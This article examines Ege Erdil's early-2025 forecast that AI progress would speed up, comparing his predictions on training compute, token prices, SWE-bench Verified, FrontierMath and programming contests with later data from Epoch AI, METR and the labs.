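# Ege Erdil's early-2025 forecast that AI progress would speed up, checked against what happened

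## What did Erdil predict, and why did he expect a speed-up?

In late February 2025 Ege Erdil published *AI progress is about to speed up*, an essay forecasting what AI systems would be able to do by the end of that year. Erdil was then a senior researcher at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, and the essay appeared in its weekly newsletter, Gradient Updates. Many observers felt that progress had been disappointing since OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. Erdil argued that this was because AI companies had barely increased the computing power used to train each model since then. He expected faster improvement because models trained with roughly ten times as much computing power were about to reach the market. He gave numbers and sample tasks, so readers can check most of the forecast against events.

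Gradient Updates is a newsletter of signed opinion. In *Announcing Gradient Updates*, Erdil (2024) described it as less formal than a paper or technical report, with one topic per issue. According to a notice on Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* page, posts reflect their authors' views and not necessarily those of Epoch as a whole. The predictions are therefore Erdil's own. He knew the field well. The bibliography entry *Ege Erdil* lists papers on algorithmic progress in language models and on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark whose scores he later forecast. He has since left Epoch, and his median date for full automation is now 2040, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

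The essay most likely came out on Friday, 21 February 2025. In it Erdil discusses Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI launched on 17 February, and counts ten months to the end of the year. Another newsletter, Transformer, quotes a passage that Erdil wrote "last week" in its 28 February issue, *Is AI progress slowing down?* Gradient Updates had started on a Friday, 6 December 2024, and another issue, Erdil's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), came out on Friday, 7 March.

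### The compute argument

Training compute is the computation used in a model's final training run, excluding earlier experiments. Researchers count it in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and write the totals with exponents, so 3e26 means 3 followed by 26 zeros. Pre-training, traditionally the largest stage, teaches a model to predict text and produces a base model. Post-training then shapes the base model, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Developers used reinforcement learning to build reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering.

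A developer can also reach the same quality with less compute by improving its methods. This is usually called algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses the term to cover better data and training techniques as well as better algorithms.

Erdil noted that GPT-4 had used about ten times as much training compute as the models before it, but that growth in training compute had nearly stopped since then. By his account, every leading model available in February 2025 except Grok 3 had a compute budget similar to GPT-4's or smaller. His main example was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put its training cost in the tens of millions of dollars, and Erdil inferred from this that it used about twice GPT-4's compute. Because that increase was small compared with the earlier tenfold one, he credited most of the improvement since GPT-4 to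 better algorithms and data.

Erdil expected the next generation to train on around 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and use about 3e26 FLOP, more than ten times GPT-4's total. An H100 can perform roughly 1e15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 100,000 of them running at 40% of their peak would reach that total in about three months. He thought developers might use 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the peak speed. He expected an even larger increase, perhaps a hundredfold, for reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Based on earlier scale-ups, he predicted a jump in performance at least as big as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

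### The arithmetic

To compare the coming scale-up with the recent past, Erdil converted it into months of algorithmic progress. He took the high end of Epoch's estimates, at which training efficiency doubles every five months. A tenfold increase in compute equals about 3.3 doublings, so its value is:

log₂(10) × 5 months ≈ 17 months of algorithmic progress

Ordinary algorithmic progress would add another ten months' worth by the end of 2025, for a total of 27 months' worth. About 23 months had passed since GPT-4's release, so Erdil was predicting more progress in the next ten months than in the previous 23, at about 2.7 times the earlier pace. In effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency with which developers use it), the forecast amounts to a gain of about 40 times by the end of the year, compared with about 24 times since GPT-4.

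A doubling time of five months is shorter than several other estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three: eight months from Epoch, six months from a guess by Amodei, and seven and a half months from work by Gundlach and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) estimates that models become three times cheaper to develop each year, which is a doubling about every seven and a half months.

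Assuming slower algorithmic progress makes the predicted speed-up larger. With a doubling every eight months, the tenfold scale-up equals 27 months of algorithmic progress, and the total by the end of 2025 rises to 37 months. The absolute gain in effective compute falls from 40 times to about 24 times, but the gain since GPT-4 falls further, from 24 times to about 7 times. Erdil's choice of a fast rate therefore gave a cautious estimate of the speed-up but a generous estimate of how far models would get.

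The size of the scale-up matters much more. If compute only tripled, the increase would be worth about eight months of progress at Erdil's rate, for a total of 18 months' worth in ten. That would still be an acceleration, but it would be less than all the progress made since GPT-4. If compute did not grow, ten months would bring ten months' worth of algorithmic progress at any doubling time, and the predicted acceleration would disappear. The calculation also depends on Erdil's assumption that a tenfold increase in compute improves a model as much as a tenfold improvement in efficiency.

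### What Grok 3 seemed to show

Only one model of the new size, Grok 3, was available when Erdil wrote. It was the first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimated training compute above 1e26 FLOP, and Erdil put it at around 3e26. As a base model, Grok 3 led its competitors by a meaningful margin, as a believer in scaling would expect. But its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked much smaller than GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5, even though the gap in compute was roughly tenfold in both cases.

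Erdil put the difference down to xAI's methods, which he thought got less out of its compute than OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods got out of theirs. He pointed out that Grok 2 had used about as much compute as GPT-4 without reaching the frontier. To isolate the effect of scale, he compared Grok 3 with Grok 2, xAI's earlier model. xAI had said at the launch that Grok 3 used 10 to 15 times as much compute as Grok 2, and Erdil saw "massive differences in performance". He concluded that the next base models from OpenAI and Anthropic should improve on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about as much. He conceded that this was probably a slight overstatement, because xAI had also been catching up on methods.

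Grok 3 was only somewhat better than R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on the American Invitational Math Exam, a competition for school students. Erdil took this as a sign that xAI had not yet spent much on reinforcement learning. He noted that more chips help less with reinforcement learning because more of the work has to happen in sequence. He still thought xAI could improve Grok 3 considerably once it learned to spend tens of millions of dollars on this stage of training.

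Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, a newsletter essay from the morning after the launch, ranks xAI behind its main rivals on efficient training, as Erdil did. But it also raises the possibility that most of Grok 3's performance came from techniques other than scaling. Erdil's comparison of two models from one laboratory does not hold the laboratory's methods constant, and xAI had published results on only four language-model evaluations.

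Transformer agreed with Erdil about Grok 3, but added that OpenAI now seemed to be behind as well. OpenAI had just released GPT-4.5, a very large model with underwhelming benchmark results. This makes Erdil's explanation harder to accept, because inefficient methods are a plausible cause when one company gets modest results from a huge training run, but the more companies get such results, the more likely it is that scaling itself brings smaller gains than it used to.

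### Why spending had stalled

Some people had already concluded from the two years of flat spending that larger training runs no longer paid off, since companies would otherwise have carried them out. Erdil considered this weak evidence, because spending had also paused after GPT-3 and he saw several practical reasons for a pause of around two years.

The most important reason to delay a big training run was that algorithms keep improving, so the same compute will produce a better model later. In the meantime, a company may do better to use its compute for experiments, serving customers or distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one). A big run becomes attractive again once enough improvements have accumulated to make the new model a large advance. Each tenfold increase in compute also requires new hardware and software engineering, and training runs at the leading labs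 sometimes fail.

The cost of hardware was another obstacle. A training run lasts a few months but the chips last a few years, so the cluster often costs ten times as much as the run. Erdil estimated that a model that costs $300 million to train requires an investment of $3 billion or more. OpenAI and Anthropic did not own such clusters, so they had to negotiate with large cloud companies. Those companies might want to see impressive results before committing the money, and they needed time to build the data centres. Even xAI, which moved unusually fast, took four months to bring 100,000 H100s online. Several of these obstacles affected all the companies at once, which would explain why they paused together.

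These reasons could explain a pause even if scaling works, but they don't prove that it does, and they give little basis for predicting when the pause should end. Erdil based his timing on the clusters that companies were bringing into service. But companies could still find better uses for the new chips than a larger pre-training run. Transformer quotes Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI executive, who thought pre-training was not the best use of compute in 2025 because reasoning still offered easier gains.

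### What he expected AI to be able to do

Erdil's rule of thumb was that AI would more or less solve the kinds of task at which it already showed some competence, and would improve more slowly at others. He therefore expected large gains in programming, mathematics, complex reasoning and short creative writing. He was much more doubtful about agency (the ability to pursue a goal over many steps) and coherence over long contexts. Both had improved little in two years, and he also cited Moravec's paradox, the idea that abilities with a long evolutionary history are especially hard to reproduce in machines.

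Two weeks later Erdil described his general approach to forecasting. He wrote that extrapolating from past progress works well for tasks that AI can already do at some basic level, but poorly for tasks that it cannot do or does very badly, where he preferred to reason from the task's intrinsic difficulty. In February he had used both kinds of argument to support his pessimism about agency. The extrapolation from two slow years is the more doubtful one by his later standard, although his warning was mainly about forecasts more than a few years ahead.

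For programming, Erdil used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model must fix 500 real problems that users reported in Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. For mathematics, he used FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems whose answers can be checked automatically. On both, he forecast the state of the art, meaning the best score reached by any AI system. His forecasts were medians, so he thought the actual score was as likely to be above each forecast as below it.

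He also made predictions about agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. At the time, OpenAI's agent Operator struggled with even the simplest computer tasks. Erdil expected agents to improve enormously by December but still be rather unimpressive, because they were starting from such a low level.

Erdil's forecast of OpenAI's revenue for calendar year 2025 was close to the company's own, which Transformer reported as $12.5 billion. Companies often quote a run rate instead, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The run rate is higher for a growing business, and the $4.5 billion Erdil expected in the last quarter corresponds to a run rate of $18 billion. He thought small improvements in agency and long-context work would raise revenue more than the larger ones in mathematics and programming, because so much ordinary work depends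 on agency and long context.

The table lists his checkable predictions. Unless it gives another time, they refer to the end of 2025.

| Subject | What Erdil predicted |
|---|---|
| Training compute | About 3e26 FLOP for a typical next-generation model, on around 100,000 H100s |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Perhaps a hundredfold increase in compute |
| Overall performance | A jump at least as big as from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 |
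| Model size | At first, perhaps ten times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as GPT-4o |
| Token prices | Two to three times higher at release for each token, the unit of text in which developers charge; lower later in the year |
| Speed | About half the previous speed at release when generating text in short contexts; faster later in the year |
| SWE-bench Verified | A best score of 90% (median) |
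| Everyday programming | Competent at most self-contained tasks involving a few files or functions; still poor at creating and managing complex software projects |
| Competitive programming | Better than any human, possibly by a significant margin |
| Compiler | Still unable to write one from scratch for a language about as complex as Rust |
| Original video game | Still unable to develop one that could ordinarily earn more than $100,000 on the games store Steam |
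| FrontierMath | A best score of around 75% (median) |
| Mathematical research | Able to give human researchers meaningful help, but not to do original research itself |
| Agent task: restaurant | Reliably finds one that meets given criteria and books a table, if a website allows it |
| Agent task: chess ratings | Reliably graphs the rating of the best engine on the Computer Chess Rating List since 2015, with at least one data point a month |
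| Agent task: company search | Reliably lists all companies with a quarterly report filed with the US securities regulator in the last 90 days, a market value of $10–50 million and over $10 million in cash |
| Agent task: video games | Still unable to play a typical single-player game from start to finish, for example more than 80% of the games published on Steam in 2025 |
| Agent task: computer repair | Still unable to solve nontrivial problems on a user's machine, such as a virtual machine that cannot connect to the internet |
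| Agent task: media editing | Still unable to do nontrivial photo or video editing, such as replacing a video's background music with standard software |
| Pokémon | Agents struggle to beat the games "for some time to come" |
| OpenAI's revenue | Around $12 billion in 2025 (median), with about $4.5 billion of it in the last quarter |
| Source of revenue growth | Mainly better agency and coherence over long contexts |

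## Did the bigger training runs arrive, and did progress speed up?

Progress was faster in 2025 than in the two years after GPT-4, as Erdil predicted, but larger training runs were not the main reason. A few companies trained much bigger models, but most of the best models used only a few times GPT-4's compute, and their developers got much of the improvement from reinforcement learning. The acceleration had begun in 2024, before Erdil made his forecast.

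### Training compute in 2025

AI companies rarely disclose their training compute, so outsiders estimate it from hardware, cost or performance. Most of the figures below are central estimates from Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 come from the data behind a later Epoch AI study of capability trends.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
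|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 1 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | 22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4e25 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4e25 (inferred from benchmark scores; probably too low) | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Probably over 1e25; no central estimate | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5e26 (speculative) | 7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 | 24 |
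| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6e25 (range 2e25 to 2e26) | 3 |

Only xAI clearly reached the 3e26 FLOP that Erdil expected of a typical next-generation model. Grok 4 was hardly a second scale-up, because it probably started from the same pre-training as Grok 3. Epoch AI assumed that the reinforcement learning xAI then added used between 10% and 100% as much compute as the pre-training, and chose a value in between. It estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million and took 246 million H100-hours.

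GPT-4.5's training compute is harder to estimate. Epoch AI inferred the figure of 6.4e25 FLOP from the model's benchmark scores, so it cannot show whether extra compute improved those scores. A model that used a huge amount of compute poorly would get a low estimate. Epoch also estimates that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed, that implies roughly 1.2e26 to 5.7e26 FLOP, or 6 to 27 times GPT-4's total. An essay on GPT-4.5, *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, puts the increase in pre-training compute at tenfold. OpenAI therefore probably carried out the scale-up that Erdil had in mind, and Anthropic may have come close with Claude Opus 4.

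However, most state-of-the-art models from the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year, but they did not reliably produce the best models.

Three months after Erdil's essay, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also projected more large training runs. It extrapolated past trends to a median estimate of ten notable models above 1e26 FLOP by 2026.

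### GPT-4.5 as a test of scaling

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, within a week of Erdil's essay, to a poor reception. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* recounts that the launch video drew attention to how little the model improved on GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 also did worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost a fiftieth as much. About six weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.5. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Anthropic's much smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version, informally called Claude 3.6 Sonnet).

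A model can disappoint as a product and still perform as well as scaling would predict. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* tests this by plotting performance against compute for eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months of 2024. The essay assumes that Meta's methods changed little over that time, so differences in compute should explain most of the differences in performance. Extending the curve to GPT-4.5's compute gives a prediction about equal to GPT-4.5's actual performance, or slightly below it. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's methods differ from Meta's and post-training had improved in the meantime.

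Erdil expected OpenAI's next base model to improve on GPT-4o by about as much as Grok 3 had improved on Grok 2. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for general ability, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, Grok 3 is 8.3 points above Grok 2, and GPT-4.5, OpenAI's next base model, is also 8.3 points above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Erdil was right on this point, though the exact match is partly luck because each score is uncertain by several points.

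The gain looked small because reasoning models had already made larger ones. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scores 142.7 on the same index, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built its early reasoning models on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and that the additional training took only 1% to 30% as much compute as training the base models. OpenAI had thus found a way to improve its models more than scaling up pre-training did, using much less compute.

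### Why GPT-5 was smaller

GPT-5 was probably the first main GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. In September 2025, Epoch AI attributed this to new post-training techniques. Before reasoning models, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new techniques, they could triple the small amount used for post-training and gain at least as much as they would from tripling the large amount used for pre-training.

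Epoch estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the newer post-training matches one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older kind. The factor of ten comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5, but Epoch argues that they were not ready for a model of that size. Post-training needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and high-quality training problems, which take time to design. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something soon, partly because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at programming. It therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model, which was also cheaper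 to serve to customers.

Chips were also in short supply. Josh You told the publication Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Each GPT generation had used about 100 times the compute of the last, and continuing that pattern would have required a pre-training run of around 1e27 FLOP. He estimated that such a run would occupy about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for customers and experiments. Erdil had listed these competing uses among the reasons for the earlier pause, but he expected them to stop holding back bigger runs in 2025.

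OpenAI did not cut its research spending when its final runs got smaller. Epoch puts its spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. More of the money went into experiments.

Erdil foresaw the growth of reinforcement learning, which he thought might increase a hundredfold. Epoch cites one estimate that developers could scale this stage tenfold every four months, which would compound to about 300-fold over ten months. Nobody outside the companies has measured the increase, and for xAI Epoch assumed only a tenfold rise between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Erdil's mistake was to expect reinforcement learning in addition to much larger base models, when OpenAI used it instead of them. By his conversion, a tenfold saving in pre-training equals a tenfold scale-up, or about 17 months of algorithmic progress. The gain from reinforcement learning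 was therefore about as large as the gain he had expected from larger base models, although o1 had delivered part of it before he wrote.

### Token prices

Erdil expected the new models' size to raise prices per token two- to threefold at release. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* compares this with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o, which makes GPT-4.5 15 times as expensive for input and 10 times for output. OpenAI launched GPT-5 at $1.25 and $10, a quarter of those GPT-4o prices for input and two-thirds for output. Grok 3 was the size Erdil expected, but xAI charged $3 and $15 for it, so the predicted increase did not occur there either.

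GPT-4.5 fits Erdil's reasoning that larger models cost more to run, but he greatly underestimated its price and did not expect OpenAI's next flagship to be cheap. Reasoning models generate many tokens before they answer, so the price per token understates what customers pay to use them.

### When did progress accelerate?

Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the scores of the 17 models that set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025, to see whether the pace had changed. The slope rises from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, and the best estimate for the date of the bend is 8 April 2024, ten months before Erdil's essay. The 90% interval for that date, March 2023 to August 2024, also falls entirely before the essay. The interval for the size of the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. The bent line scored better than a straight one in about 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending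 on how heavily Epoch penalised the extra complexity. Epoch did not test it against a smooth exponential curve.

METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months. Its 2026 revision put the doubling time at about four months for models from 2024 and 2025. Epoch also found that progress in METR's data sped up by about 40% in October 2024.

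Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made a broader comparison. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures and tested how well each one predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

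Progress accelerated on three of the four measures, all except WeirdML. On those three, two separate straight lines fitted the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several steadily accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise rate. Epoch also noted that developers began to use more computation for each answer at around the same time, which makes the causes hard to separate.

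WeirdML may be an exception because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably. The measures that accelerated focus on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers and reinforcement learning works best, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

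### Testing the headline claim

Erdil predicted more progress in the last ten months of 2025 than in the 23 months after GPT-4's release. This can be tested directly with the ECI. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro, the best model at the end of 2025, scores 155.1. Whether the prediction held depends on which model is counted as the best in February 2025.

| Frontier in February 2025 | Gain since GPT-4 | Gain by the end of 2025 | Points a month, before and after |
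|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (142.7) | 16.5 | 12.4 | 0.7 and 1.2 |
| GPT-4.5, leaving out reasoning models (137.6) | 11.4 | 17.4 | 0.5 and 1.7 |

The claim fails if the baseline includes o1, because the later period brought about three-quarters as much progress as the earlier one, although its monthly pace was 1.7 times as high. If the baseline excludes reasoning models, the claim holds easily, and the later period's monthly pace was about three and a half times as high.

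The first comparison is fairer because OpenAI had released o1 two months before the essay, and Erdil's claim covered all progress since GPT-4. He also mentioned o3, which OpenAI had previewed but not released. Using the released version of o3 as the baseline would make the shortfall much larger, with gains of 20.9 points before it and 8.0 after. But GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. At the top of that range, the gains before and after o1 would be almost equal.

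In METR's figures, the gains before and after o1 are closer to equal. In the data that Epoch AI used, the time horizon rises from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 39 minutes for o1, and then to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Both increases are about 7.3-fold, or 2.9 doublings. This would put the pace in 2025 at about 2.3 times the earlier one, not far below the 2.7 times that Erdil's arithmetic implied. But the 90% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes, so the gain after o1 could easily be smaller or larger than the one before it.

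Erdil also predicted a jump at least as big as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and he was probably right. In an earlier version of the ECI that includes GPT-3.5, that jump is 7.2 points, while the frontier gained 11.7 points between o1 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The scores for the older models are especially uncertain. Few people experienced the gain as a single leap, because companies released so many models in between. Wildeford wrote in *GPT-5* that the consensus after the model's launch seemed to be that it was an incremental improvement. The model scores only 2.5 points above o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, but almost 24 points above GPT-4.

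The timing counts against Erdil's forecast more than the size of the gain does. A rise of 12.4 points in just over ten months is about 14 points a year, the same rate at which Epoch AI finds reasoning models have advanced since September 2024. Progress had already reached this pace before Erdil's essay, and it showed no sign of speeding up further when the new clusters came into service.

### Disputes over measuring the pace

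All these comparisons assume that a point on the scale means the same amount of progress everywhere. Epoch's model predicts a score on each benchmark as

score = σ(a(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The choice of curve determines how far apart two models appear. Another curve could fit the scores about as well and rank the models in almost the same order, while stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others. Time horizons have a natural unit, but they raise a similar problem. Measured in minutes instead of doublings, the gain after o1 is about seven times the gain before it, and Erdil's claim succeeds overwhelmingly.

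Both measures may also be distorted in the same way. Many of the benchmarks added to the ECI from 2024 onwards test mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, where reasoning models are strong, and they tend to separate models more sharply than older benchmarks do. METR's test set likewise combines very short software tasks with longer ones, and the faster trend begins at about the point where models move from the very short tasks to the longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady improvement could look like acceleration.

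Epoch AI's model allows benchmarks to differ in how sharply they separate AI models. In its 2026 study, Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, including one that prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress, and reached the same broad conclusions each time. Those checks do not rule out the artefact, because the model still assumes the same basic curve for every benchmark. But correcting for it would probably not make Erdil's main claim hold, because any inflation would affect all of the gain after o1 and only part of the gain before it.

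Another objection is that reinforcement learning may have sped up progress only temporarily. While this stage took up only about 1% of training compute, developers could multiply it without adding much to the total. Once it uses about as much compute as pre-training, tripling it greatly increases the total. In September 2025 Epoch AI thought reinforcement learning compute could not keep growing at its existing rate for much more than another year. This objection matters more for forecasts of later years, since even a one-off gain would count towards progress in 2025.

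Progress on the ECI did not clearly slow in the first half of 2026. The top score rose another 7.4 points between GPT-5.2 Pro in December and Claude Fable 5 in June, or close to 15 points a year. None of the models released in July and the first half of August beat Fable 5, but a gap of that length was consistent with Epoch AI's trend.

### Did larger runs return in 2026?

Epoch expected training compute to start growing again with GPT-6, but there is still no public evidence of a training run larger than Grok 4's. Epoch's summary of key findings, which lists data from July 2026, still has Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5e26 FLOP. Josh You had told Transformer that he did not expect a pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027.

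Companies disclose so little that a bigger run could have happened unnoticed, and they now have the hardware for one. The largest data centre in Epoch's summary, Amazon and Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. Training there for three months at 40% of peak speed would take about 2e27 FLOP, or 100 times GPT-4's total.

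## Were the programming and mathematics forecasts right?

Erdil overestimated both benchmark scores. At the end of 2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, against a forecast of 90%, and the best on FrontierMath was 40.7%, against a forecast of 75%. But faulty questions account for most of the gap on FrontierMath. Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of the problems, and the best model of December 2025 scores 74% on the corrected version. Erdil was close to right about programming contests and about the state of mathematical research at the end of the year.

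### SWE-bench Verified

For each problem, a model receives a user's report of an issue and the project's code as it stood before the developers fixed it. The model edits the code without seeing the tests used for grading, and succeeds if the tests that failed before now pass and the others still pass. Most of the problems are small. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that reviewers expected 39% of them to take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, and another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. Nearly half of the problems come from one project, the web framework Django.

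When Erdil wrote, the best score was 71.7%, which OpenAI had announced for the unreleased o3. He therefore expected a gain of about 18 points in ten months, and the actual gain was half that. Much of it came after August, when the best score was still 74.9%. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9% under 24 November.

Scores on this benchmark depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and limits. Brand and Denain found that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. A version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 33% with Brand and Denain's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Developers usually publish results from a scaffold that suits their own model.

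The leading models of late 2025 show the same effect on a smaller scale. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports 80.0% for GPT-5.2. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* gives 77% and 74% for the two models in Epoch's own tests. The essay *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* cites 74.4% and 71.8% from the benchmark's official website. Epoch runs 484 of the 500 problems, without internet access, and deletes each project's later history so that a model cannot look up the human solution. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an overhaul of the scaffold and token limits in February 2026 raised Epoch's scores significantly. The best models of 2025 fell well short of 90% under any of these conditions.

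Models had come closer to that level collectively. Epoch AI found that, between them, models had solved 87% of the problems at least once across its many runs, which was still slightly below Erdil's forecast.

Epoch doubted that faulty problems had held scores down to 80%. A model cannot reliably pass a test that rejects correct answers, but Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025 that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, which would have left 90% just about attainable. They checked 40 of the 85 problems that none of the five best entries on the public leaderboard had solved, and judged 14 invalid.

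OpenAI found more faults when it reviewed the benchmark more closely. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. Some tests required a detail that the problem description never mentioned, such as the name of a new function, and others checked for extra features that the description left out.

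Those 82 problems are about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem would score about 84%, and it would need to pass at least 32 of the faulty ones to reach 90%. Erdil's median was therefore probably higher than a model could score through programming skill alone. The faulty problems explain only part of his miss, because the best score was also below 84%.

Models do solve some of the faulty problems, and OpenAI attributes this partly to contamination, meaning that the problems or their solutions were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning referred to the version of Django that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns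 about each problem. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification code.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. Anthropic kept reporting them, and its Claude Mythos Preview passed 90% that spring, scoring 93.9% according to LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified*. Erdil's forecast for the benchmark was therefore only a few months early. But a score that high requires solving about 50 of the 82 problems that OpenAI judged faulty, so memorised solutions may have contributed. The best score in Epoch's own tests is 83%, and Epoch now labels the benchmark "flawed".

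Contamination does not explain all of the progress in programming. OpenAI moved to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which it found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers. It later reported that the best models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Erdil also predicted that AI would competently handle most self-contained programming tasks involving a few files or functions. A score of about 80% supports him, but code can pass the tests without being good enough for a project to accept. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), AI-written fixes that had passed were reviewed by maintainers, who decide which changes (known as pull requests, or PRs) enter a project. They would have rejected many of the fixes. They accepted only 68% of the original human fixes, so METR measured the AI fixes against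 that rate instead of 100%.

### Programming contests

Erdil expected AI to be "superhuman at pure competitive programming, possibly by a significant margin". OpenAI entered systems in three major contests in 2025, and their results ranged from sixth place to a perfect score.

| Contest | Human competitors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AtCoder World Tour Finals, heuristic division (July) | About a dozen of the world's best, competing individually | OpenAI's system came second |
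| International Olympiad in Informatics (August) | 330 secondary-school students, competing individually | OpenAI's system scored enough for sixth place and a gold medal |
| ICPC World Finals (September) | 139 university teams of three | OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11 |

At the Olympiad, OpenAI competed in a separate online track for AI. Its system had no internet access and the same five-hour sessions and 50-submission limit as the students. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) also gave AI systems the same five hours as the human teams. OpenAI used several models together. GPT-5, which was already on sale, produced correct answers to 11 problems, and an unreleased experimental model solved the hardest one on its ninth submission. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, which would have placed it second among the teams.

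The ICPC result comes close to meeting Erdil's wording. The ICPC was the latest of the three contests and the closest to what programmers usually mean by competitive programming, which is solving short problems with exact answers under a strict time limit. The result cannot show a wide margin, because a system that solves every problem has no room to do better. It also does not show that AI could beat the best competitors of any age, since both the ICPC and the Olympiad are for students.

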